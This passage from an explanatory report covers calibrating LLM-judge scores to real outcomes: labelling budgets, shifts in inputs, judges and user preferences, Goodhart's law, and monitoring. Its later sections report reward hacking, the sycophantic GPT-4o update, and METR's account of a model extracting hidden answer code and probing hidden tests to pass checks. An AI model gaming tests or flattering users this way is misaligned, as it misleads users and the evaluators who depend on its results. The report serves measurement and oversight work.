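If a = 0.04 and b = 0.01, the judge's scores explain 80% of the variation in outcomes. If labels also cost 16 times as much as scores, the best ratio of labels to scores is √(0.01/(0.04 × 16)) = 1/8, or one label for every eight scores. Labels then take up two-thirds of the budget and account for two-thirds of the estimate's variance. These two shares always match at the best split, so a team can check an existing budget by comparing them.

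Landesberg and Narayan apply this check to their own benchmark. With 1,000 scored prompts and 50 labels, uncertainty about the map made up about 90% of the variance, but labels took only about 44% of the spending. They calculate that the best ratio was 17 labels per 100 prompts, rather than the five they used. At that ratio, the same budget would cover about 490 prompts and 83 labels, and the standard error would fall by only about 13%, so the split doesn't have to be exact.

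The support company's yes-or-no outcomes are harder to predict, with a = 0.09 and b = 0.15. At the same prices, the company should buy about one label for every three scores. Even with that split, the variance would be only 11% lower than if it spent the whole budget on labels. The judge becomes more valuable as labels get more expensive relative to scores.

If one map serves P policies, Landesberg and Narayan multiply the best number of labels per prompt by √P, because every policy benefits from the same labels. This applies only when the company trusts the map to hold across those policies. A residual-corrected estimate needs a random labelled sample from each policy, so the company must pay for each policy's labels separately.

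## How changes in inputs, judges and preferences break calibration

A map that a support company fits and thoroughly tests in March can be wrong by September, even if the company never edits the assistant's prompt. The average outcome at a given score, E[Y | S], depends on which conversations get that score, how the judge assigns it and what customers count as a solved problem. If any of these changes, E[Y | S] can change too, while the map f still returns the values fitted in March.

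### A changed mix of cases

Take a judge that scores answers from 1 to 10 and is too generous to long ones. Among answers with a score of 8, short ones succeed 80% of the time and long ones 60%. When a quarter of these answers are long,

f(8) = 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.75.

If the share of long answers rises to three-quarters, the correct value becomes

f(8) = 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.65.

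The judge hasn't changed, and short and long answers each succeed as often as before. The old map is ten points too high because it averages over the old mix of short and long answers. A map with length as an input would still be right, since it would store 0.80 and 0.60 separately. This is a good reason to add covariates to a map that has to last, but they only protect against changes in variables the team recorded.

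A change in the user population can break calibration in the same way. The support company's f(4) = 0.80 was an average of 85% for English conversations and 65% for Spanish ones, weighted by the quarter of conversations scoring 4 that were in Spanish. If the company expands abroad and the Spanish share rises to three-quarters, the correct value of f(4) falls to 0.70. A team that doesn't record language might conclude that customers have become harder to please, when only the mix of languages has changed.

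### A changed base rate

The base rate is the overall share of good answers. A judge might pass 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, whatever the base rate.

| Share of answers that are good | Good answers passed, per 100 | Bad answers passed, per 100 | Chance that a passed answer is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 15 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 64 | 6 | 0.91 |
| 20% | 16 | 24 | 0.40 |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but a pass means something different in each.

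With a graded score, Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The odds of success at every score are multiplied by the same factor:

new odds at score s = old odds at score s × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

Suppose the share of problems solved falls from 60% to 40%, while solved and unsolved conversations each keep the same distribution of scores. The odds at every score are multiplied by a factor of (0.4/0.6)/(0.6/0.4) = 0.44. At a score of 4, odds of 4 to 1 become 1.78 to 1, so the correct f(4) drops from 0.80 to 0.64. At a score of 3, the correct value drops from 0.50 to 0.31.

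The old map notices only part of this fall. Its average prediction is 0.75 for solved conversations and 0.37 for unsolved ones, so at the new base rate it predicts 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.37 = 0.52. The true share fell by 20 points and the estimate fell by less than eight. For a calibrated map and a yes-or-no outcome, the fraction it picks up is

E[f(S) | Y = 1] − E[f(S) | Y = 0] = Var(f(S))/Var(Y),

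which is the squared correlation between prediction and outcome, about 0.38 here. The weaker the judge, the more closely the estimate sticks to the old base rate.

The class-balance experiment by Landesberg and Narayan, described earlier, shows the same effect in real votes, although there the labelled slice had the unusual base rate. The map's errors of up to 0.14 mean that it closed only about a third of the gap between the two base rates, and the bias grew linearly with the mismatch. The misclassification correction (the Rogan–Gladen formula) had an average absolute bias below 0.007 across all the shifts, which Landesberg and Narayan call a genuine advantage for teams that can't control which cases get labels.

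### Which relationship stays fixed

The calibration map remains valid after a change if E[Y | S] stays the same. The misclassification correction remains valid if P(S | Y) stays the same, meaning that good answers get the same distribution of scores as before, and so do bad ones. When the base rate changes, both conditions can hold only if the judge is perfect.

Medical statisticians and machine-learning researchers have names for these cases. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three:

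- covariate shift, where the inputs change but their relationship to the outcome does not, as when a hospital starts to see older patients;
- label shift, where the outcome becomes more or less common but looks the same when it occurs, as with flu in winter;
- concept drift, where the relationship between inputs and outcome changes, for instance because doctors adopt a new treatment.

Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept drift depends on which inputs the map uses. A rise in long answers is covariate shift for a map that includes length. For a map that uses only the score, the same rise changes the average outcome at a score of 8, which is the harmful part of concept drift.

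A change in the mix of inputs can also make the misclassification correction inaccurate. Suppose half of all answers are right, whether short or long, and the judge passes 80% of right answers, 20% of wrong short ones and 53% of wrong long ones. If long answers go from a quarter to three-quarters of all answers, the share of wrong answers that pass rises from 28% to 45%. The true success rate is still 0.50, but the map fitted before the change gives 0.54, and the correction, using the old error rates, gives 0.66.

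| What changes | Calibration map on the score | Misclassification correction |
|---|---|---|
| More cases at some scores, with the same average outcome at each score | Still right | Usually biased |
| More good answers, with the same spread of scores for good and for bad ones | Biased | Still right |
| More long answers, which the judge overrates | Biased, unless length is an input | Usually biased |

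Scores alone aren't enough to tell which row applies. If the support company's average prediction drops to 0.52, the solved share may really be 0.52, because more conversations fall into the low-scoring groups and each group is still solved at its usual rate, or it may be 0.40, as in the base-rate example. The same 10,000 scores could occur in either case, and only new labels can distinguish them. Dolin and colleagues raise the same problem for tests of covariate shift, which assume that the relationship between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed and usually provide no way to check.

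Clinical prediction models had these problems long before LLM judges did. Dolin and colleagues list changes in patient demographics, clinical practice, equipment, disease patterns and data collection among the causes of declining performance. Clinicians often check deployed models by hand and at irregular intervals, using averages that can hide a decline in one group of patients. A review that Dolin and colleagues cite found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

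### Judges that providers update or replace

An LLM judge's score for the same answer can change over time. Spotify warns that a map fitted today may not be valid in six months, even if the model is nominally the same. Several studies from 2026 have measured how much scores change when a newer model replaces the old one.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of an older version and its successor.

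| Change of judge | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51, 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55, 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47, 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50, 0.53 |

Correlation with the human scores held steady or rose slightly every time. A team that monitored only correlation would have approved the move to Sonnet 4.6, then seen the same essays score 133 points lower, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores. Quadratically weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that, unlike correlation, responds to the level of the scores, changed detectably in four of the five pairs. Access to Sonnet 4 ended partway through the study, so a team using it would have needed a new judge anyway.

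The changes can be larger. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, asked 20 models to review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. Across 183 randomly drawn submissions, the share rated on the accepting side of the scale fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Opus 5.5, released in September. On a separate set of 57 papers, the gap was 44 points, but the two versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.73. Two runs of the same version had correlations of 0.87 and 0.94. Even with instructions to accept about 30% of papers, the older version accepted 92% of a sample of about two dozen, and the newer one accepted 12%.

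To find the source of the change, Guo removed the scores from each version's written critiques and had both versions rate them. Averaged over the two versions' ratings, the accepted share was 35 percentage points lower with the newer critiques than with the older ones. When rewritten neutrally, the newer critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older ones. A third model found that the papers' text supported most of the weaknesses in both sets (83% and 87%). Much of the added severity therefore seems to come from finding more faults, and less of it from using the scale more strictly. Guo ran the audit before the conference announced its decisions, so it can't show which version predicts them better.

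A newer judge can be harsher or more lenient than the one it replaces, so a team can't plan for a shift in one direction. Two of Sunkavalli's five changes made the judge more lenient. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested three changes on research proposals with open-weight models. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a specially constructed set of proposals, but not clearly so on a wider pool. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score.

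Zhang and Yang explain these differences with a simple model of a judge. It forms a set of assessments z(x) of an item x, such as its soundness and novelty, and combines them into a score:

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b),

where w holds the weight on each criterion, b is an offset and g is an increasing function. A change in b makes every item look better or worse but keeps them in order, so one increasing function can convert old scores into new ones. A change in w reorders items, and no function of the old score can restore the order, because two items with equal old scores may now have different ones. If g goes flat, different items get the same score.

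The Mistral judge failed in this last way. It still wrote specific criticisms of each proposal, and its defect counts still separated good proposals from flawed ones, but its scores reflected almost none of this. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and the collapse didn't occur when the same model reviewed code. The proposals in the top 30% differed by 59% between the old version and the new one.

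Across the Qwen and Gemma changes, a single increasing map from one judge's scores to another's could correct the average but removed less than 8% of the item-by-item variation. A company that collects new outcomes can instead fit a calibrated map from the new judge's scores to those outcomes, whichever parameter changed. But for a judge like Mistral Small 3.2, that map would be nearly constant, so it would be useful for little more than estimating an average.

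Pinning a judge, which means always calling one fixed version, avoids these changes while the provider keeps that version available, but it doesn't make the scores repeatable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 as judges on the Arena-Hard benchmark. The two versions ranked about 5 of 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. When each version judged the same items again, 5% of verdicts flipped for one and 15% for the other. Because noise flattens the fitted slope, a map fitted on the steadier version would be too steep for the noisier one.

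Chatbots that companies host and update are harder to keep at a fixed version. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) repeatedly asked several chatbots for ratings in the weeks before the US midterm elections. For four of the configurations, ratings of presidential actions given 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average, while same-day ratings from different chatbots differed by 0.67 to 0.88. Switching chatbots therefore changed the ratings more than waiting 25 days did. The chatbots could search the web, so some of the drift may reflect news about the actions.

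### Users who change

Customers can also change what they count as a good answer while the judge stays fixed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found this in 1.26 million blind votes on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. Every vote compared two models whose versions never changed. Voters could choose a winner, declare a tie or say that both answers were bad.

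For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. In 14 pairs that voters saw often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend. Rising expectations on this scale would invalidate a level claim within months, but most ranking claims would still hold.

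The rise had two sources. Individual voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The public log contains no prompt text, so voters may have been asking harder questions in ways the researchers couldn't measure. But the rise also appeared among easy English prompts, and it persisted after the researchers adjusted for topic, language and difficulty.

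Novelty can instead raise ratings at first. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B to produce warmer versions that sought a relationship with the user and colder ones that avoided it. About 2,000 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference had fallen to 4 points. Helpfulness ratings differed little between the versions and stayed stable.

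The map from a first-session rating to later ratings thus depends on the product. Engagement ratings rose by 0.19 points per session for the colder versions and fell by 0.17 for the warmer ones. Over 19 further sessions, a map fitted on the colder versions would add about 3.6 points to a first rating, but ratings of the warmer versions fell by about 3.2. The early gain in the Pinterest badge experiment also faded.

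Kirk and colleagues also found that the warmer versions changed what people wanted. Users became more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship, even as the conversations became less engaging. Four weeks of use did not detectably improve their psychological or social health. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found in experiments that sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human for their next conversation. They chose immediately afterwards, so the effect may be short-lived. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people felt closer to a model and disclosed more to it over repeated sessions, but it doesn't establish that one caused the other.

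When a system can alter what its users want, an outcome such as "still using it next month" becomes ambiguous. A rise may mean that the product serves people better, or that it has made them want more of it. (Training the system to raise that number makes matters worse, through optimisation pressure.)

### Raters who revise their criteria

Labels can drift within an afternoon. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a model that extracted names of entities from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants began by failing any output that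 included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most of the entities were proper nouns.

The study, with nine people and one task, is too small to show how common criteria drift is. To see how drift affects a map, suppose a rater passes 40% of the first 50 answers with a score of 3, then relaxes the standard and passes 60% of the next 50. The fitted f(3) is 0.50, which is wrong under both standards. If the rater grades all of policy A's answers before policy B's, the relaxed standard will give B an apparent advantage. Mixing the two policies' answers at random prevents this, and regrading the early answers at the end shows whether the standard changed.

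### Past, present or considered preferences

When regrading reveals a conflict between a person's earlier and later judgements, statistics can't settle which judgement should count. One of Shankar's participants twice gave an output a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades, despite thinking the output was fine. Shankar and colleagues comment that this may be good labelling practice but is bad for alignment with what the person wants. On that view, Y should follow the person's present preferences.

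A fixed standard is also useful. On Chatbot Arena, a model drawn from the August 2024 contests would be expected to score about 78% against one drawn from May 2023. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes went from 19.4% to 20.6% over the same period. Voters judged by their current standards, so their votes didn't show the large improvement that a fixed standard would. Chen and colleagues recommend dating absolute verdicts and comparing them with verdicts on unchanging reference models, so that labels from different months have the same meaning. A developer can then tell whether its product has improved, but a company forecasting renewals needs to know what customers think now.

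A third option is to define Y by considered preferences, meaning what people would want with enough experience and information. One reason is that short-term preferences, which developers typically use in training, overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run, as Kirk and colleagues conclude. Present preferences are also unreliable if the product has shaped them, since someone attached to a companion may still say they want it even as they enjoy it less and less. But somebody has to decide how much experience and information is enough, and they may end up replacing the user's preferences with their own. Asking people again after a month is a workable approximation, but it makes labels slower to collect and more expensive.

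The choice partly depends on why a standard changed. The Arena voters may have come to expect more from the same answers, or they may have learned to spot flaws they used to miss, and the votes look the same either way. If they had been missing flaws, their early votes were mistakes, and considered preferences would match the later ones. If they came to expect more, an old answer is as good as it ever was.

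A company can avoid some of this dispute by putting the date and the standard into the definition of Y. "Solved, according to this month's customers" and "solved, according to the written criteria of March 2026" are different outcomes. A company that needs both for separate decisions can collect both kinds of label and fit two maps to the same judge scores.

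## What happens to calibration when a system is optimised against its proxy

Teams also use proxy scores to improve the system being scored, and this can break calibration even if the customers, their questions and the judge stay the same. The support company might have its assistant write several answers and send the highest-scoring one, or train the assistant to write higher-scoring answers, and these two methods affect the map differently.

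### Selecting from an unchanged policy

In best-of-n sampling, the assistant writes n answers to a prompt, the judge scores them all, and the customer sees the one with the highest score. Suppose the company has a correct map f(S, X) for single answers, where X is the prompt. Let Sᵢ be the score of answer i, Yᵢ the outcome if the customer sees that answer, and J the number of the winning answer. For a prompt x,

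E[Yᵢ | J = i, Sᵢ = s, other scores, X = x]

= E[Yᵢ | Sᵢ = s, other scores, X = x], because the scores alone decide which answer wins;

= E[Yᵢ | Sᵢ = s, X = x], because the assistant writes each answer independently;

= f(s, x), because the policy hasn't changed.

This is true whichever answer wins and whatever the losers scored, so the map is still correct for the winners. Some winners owe their high scores to luck, but f already accounts for that, since the average outcome at a score of 5 includes the lucky 5s. Raw scores are not corrected for luck. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n to an auction, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

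The derivation requires length to be an input to the map if the company also prefers short answers when it picks a winner. It also requires the company to apply the map to the score that decided the winner. If the company scores the winners again and applies the map to the new scores, it will underestimate the winners, because the map adjusts each new score as if it came from an ordinary answer that may have been lucky.

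A map that ignores the prompt can become miscalibrated when answers are selected by score. Suppose half the customers ask how-to questions and half dispute a bill, and the judge gives only high and low scores. Half of the how-to answers get a high score, and 90% of those succeed. Only 10% of the billing answers get a high score, and 50% of those succeed. A pooled map fitted on single answers predicts a success rate of 0.83 for a high score, because five out of six high-scoring answers are to how-to questions. With best-of-8, nearly every how-to question has a high-scoring winner, but so do 57% of the billing disputes, so the success rate among high-scoring winners falls to 0.75.

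Selection also favours high scores, where there are few labels. If 250 answers are chosen at random for labelling, only about two or three will be in the top 1% of scores. But if every prompt has the same distribution of scores, 63% of best-of-100 winners will come from that top 1% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63).

The outcomes of the highest-scoring answers can determine whether selection helps at all. Suppose the average outcome equals the percentile of the score, rising from 0 to 0.95, but drops to 0.20 in the top 5%, where the judge gives fluent nonsense high scores.

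| Answers per prompt | Winners from the top 5% of scores | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.46 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.66 |
| 16 | 56% | 0.51 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.26 |

The average outcome at each score is the same in every row, so a map that was correct in one row would be correct in all of them. The company could avoid the fall by choosing the answer with the highest f(S, X) instead of the highest S, but it would have to know that f drops. With 250 labels, it would have about 12 in the top 5%, enough to reveal a drop this large. If the drop began at the 99th percentile, it would have only two or three labels above that point, and an isotonic map would be flat there.

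Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the average true outcome either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. In one experiment, they generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relationship between proxy and true reward at the top of the range. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, a tuned, softer selection rule achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards. Because they introduced the flaw themselves, the experiment measures the effect of such a flaw but not how common it is.

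### Training changes the answers behind each score

The last step of the derivation fails under training, because the policy changes. The average outcome at a score is an average over all the answers a that could receive it:

E[Y | S = s, X = x] = Σ P(a | s, x) E[Y | a, x].

Selecting by score doesn't change P(a | s, x), the mix of answers at each score, but training can. Suppose that, for some prompt, 95% of the assistant's answers with a score of 5 contain a real fix, which solves the problem 99% of the time. The other 5% only reassure the customer, and the problem goes away 39% of the time. Then f(5) = 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.39 = 0.96. If reassurance is easier to learn and training raises its share of the answers scoring 5 to half, the correct value of f(5) falls to 0.69.

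*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, systematic bias and random noise. In these terms, reward hacking is training that raises the bias while true quality stays flat or falls.

In theory, training could preserve the map from score to outcome. The usual method for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained to score highly on that model. Most versions subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained chatbot's probabilities have moved from the original's. The exact solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(S/β), up to normalisation, where S is the score and β is the strength of the penalty.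 Two answers to the same prompt with the same score get the same multiplier, so the mix of answers at each score doesn't change. But in practice, training adjusts parameters that all answers share, so making one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others, whatever their scores.

Even the exact solution can make outcomes worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, with true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The third answer is rare at first, so reward and acceptability are initially positively correlated, but strong optimisation selects that answer because it has the highest reward. A calibrated map would map its reward to the correct value of 0.4, provided someone had labelled that rare answer.

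Rewriting a prompt until its scores improve also changes the policy, even though the model stays the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), which compares reward hacking through training, selection and prompts, cites a contract-analysis test with 47 cases. In that test, exploiting the evaluation produced a pass rate of 100%, compared with a clean baseline of 68.1%.

### The four forms of Goodhart's law

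Goodhart's law is usually stated as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

| Form | What goes wrong | Does a calibrated map correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | Yes, if the policy is unchanged |
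| Extremal | At extreme scores, the usual relationship no longer holds | Only with enough labels at those scores |
| Causal | Someone raises the score in a way that doesn't raise the outcome | Usually not |
| Adversarial | Another agent exploits the score for its own ends | No, because the agent can adapt to the new map |

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, noise in the score flattens the fitted slope, as it does with a judge's scores. If the score is the true outcome plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed, the calibration map is a straight line that shrinks high scores towards the average. The line slopes upward, so choosing a higher score still improves the expected outcome. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional form the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule is enough to correct for it.

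Heavy-tailed errors, where huge errors are not very rare, can overturn that conclusion. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors have a heavier power-law tail than the true outcome, the two become negatively correlated among the top scores. An extreme score is then more likely to come from an extreme error than from an extremely good answer. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the proxy further makes the expected outcome worse. A correct map would show this decline, but fitting it requires labels in the tail, and ordinary samples contain few.

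Causal failures can persist even if the map includes the feature that changed. In ordinary data, long answers may be better because they contain more information. If the company tells its assistant to write at length, it will get long answers without the extra information, and a map that uses length as an input will overestimate their quality. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is teaching students general test-taking skills, which raises their scores on two tests but weakens the relationship between those scores.

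### Over-optimised reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a GPT-3-style policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

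The gold score rose and then fell as the proxy score went up. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and so did less damage when pushed hard.

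Gao and colleagues also rescaled each proxy's scores to fit the gold model's preferences on held-out comparisons. Mismatched units therefore don't explain the divergence, and calibration on ordinary answers didn't prevent it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves answers away from those the proxy was trained on.

In their experiment, selection and training with reinforcement learning also produced broadly similar gold scores at a given average proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak. Movement into unfamiliar scores may therefore have mattered more there than a changed mix of answers at each score. Because the gold model stood in for people, the study could not measure errors in human labels.

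Recent studies find the same divergence with LLM judges that grade answers against written criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score of a model trained on medical questions peaked at 31.2% on a different medical test at about step 240. The gold score then averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy rose to 72%. In a second experiment, with science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

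Optimising against some proxies never improves the true reward, even at first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model trained on surface features of its answers raised its proxy reward from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, so stopping early would only have saved computing time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI completed an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

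A thumbs-up is a reasonable proxy for a helpful answer as long as no model is trained on it. But people also approve of answers that agree with them, so training can increase the approval rate by making the model agree with users more often.

The pre-release checks had much the same weakness. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it. But that test relied on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which could easily reward the same agreeableness that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released it anyway. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change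 over time.

The case is weaker evidence about the thumbs signal in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. Its account includes no measurements of each change's separate effect. The company now says it will block a launch over qualitative concerns even when live tests look good.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the meaning of a passed test

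In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The proxy S is whether a submission passes the task's automatic checks, and the outcome Y is whether the model solved the task within the rules.

METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

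| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Counting cheating as failure is right if Y means success within the rules. The resulting figure understates the model's capability, however, if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids assuming the model would have failed them, but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

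The behaviour resembles adversarial Goodhart, which Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to produce. METR doesn't establish that training against automatic tests caused it, and thinks prompts and task wording also affect how often models cheat. A calibration map would need labels for Y, which depend on detecting the cheating. METR warns that if future models show much less visible misbehaviour, they may have learned to evade detection. The labels would then have to come from a check the model can't anticipate.

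### Labels from the current policy

The most direct remedy is to label answers from the policy as it changes, and refit the map or reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of dividing training into k rounds with a fresh reward model for each. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, the final gold score is

d(α − β log d + β log k).

Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, but going from three to four adds only 0.29βd. New labels don't change the α term, so they don't remove the regressional error.

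Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on small language models, with a larger reward model supplying the labels in place of people. In the first round, the larger model's score (the gold score) fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at large distances. The best results came from training each new reward model on all the labels so far and restarting the policy from its original version. Gains faded after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. When the policy continued from its latest version instead, it did not recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a newer reward model.

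This remedy is slow when the outcome takes a long time to observe. If a problem counts as solved only after seven days without further contact, the company has to wait a week between rounds or use labels from an older policy.

### Penalties for leaving the labelled region

A KL penalty helps keep the policy close to the answers that people have labelled. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty made training settle sooner, as early stopping would, but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

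Distance is also an imperfect guide to harm, because a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal and a large one can be harmless. Khalaf and colleagues cite work showing that a KL penalty may not prevent reward hacking when the proxy's errors have heavy tails. In that case, a policy can raise its average score by giving a little probability to answers whose scores are far too high, and the penalty for such a small shift is low.

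For best-of-n, the equivalent is to rely less on the top score. Soft best-of-n does this by picking a candidate at random, with higher scores more likely to be picked, instead of always taking the highest. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on robot-control models with 75 candidates per choice and found only a modest benefit. No single setting gave both the most safe task completions and the fewest safety violations. Another option is to average several reward models, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that such ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

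### Early stopping on the true outcome

A team can also measure Y at intervals during training and stop when Y begins to fall. This works even if nobody knows how the policy is exploiting the proxy, but small declines take many labels to detect. If outcomes were yes-or-no, the team would need about 3,600 labels at each of the two checkpoints compared for an 80% chance of detecting the three-point decline in the medical experiment, and about 80 at each for the 22-point fall in the science experiment.

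Khalaf and colleagues use a one-time sample of true rewards to choose n for best-of-n sampling. They estimate how the true reward varies with the percentile of the proxy score, then calculate the n at which the average true reward stops rising. The chosen n is valid only for the policy and judge that produced the sample, and it depends heavily on the few labels at the highest proxy scores.

Choosing the version with the best measured outcome creates its own winner's curse. Suppose ten versions of the assistant each solve 60% of problems, and the company labels 200 conversations from each. By chance, the version with the highest measured share will appear to solve about 65%. The company needs a new labelled sample from that version before reporting the share of problems it solves.

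## Monitoring calibration over time

The support company has to keep checking its map after launch to find out when the map stops being right. The easiest signals to collect don't require labels.

### Signals with and without labels

Every day, the company can see the share of conversations at each score, the mix of languages and topics, the length of the answers and the version of the judge. These signals are available a week before any outcome. A new judge version alone justifies labeling a new batch immediately.

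As the base-rate example showed, none of them can show whether E[Y | S] has changed. The score distribution can also shift while the map stays correct. In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) simulated a mortgage lender's monthly predictions, varying the spread of scores but keeping the relationship between score and outcome fixed. The population stability index, a standard banking measure of how far a score distribution has shifted, exceeded its usual alarm threshold in every simulation.

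Dolin and colleagues therefore separate tests for a change in the data from tests for a decline in performance, which need outcomes. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that a monitor should ignore benign shifts and raise an alarm only when a measure such as accuracy or calibration gets significantly worse.

Monitoring calibration requires regularly labeling a random sample of current conversations. The company could pick 50 a week and follow up with each customer. Complaints would be easier to collect, but they come only from conversations that failed.

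Monitoring should track the residual, Y − f(S). If customers start asking harder questions and the scores and outcomes fall together, the residuals still average zero, and the map's predictions correctly reflect the decline.

### Why repeated tests fail

If the company ran a t-test on each week's 50 residuals at the 5% level, it would get at least one false alarm in 93% of years without drift, and 2.6 a year on average. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the map hasn't drifted, so the chance that 52 independent tests produce none is 0.95⁵² = 0.07.

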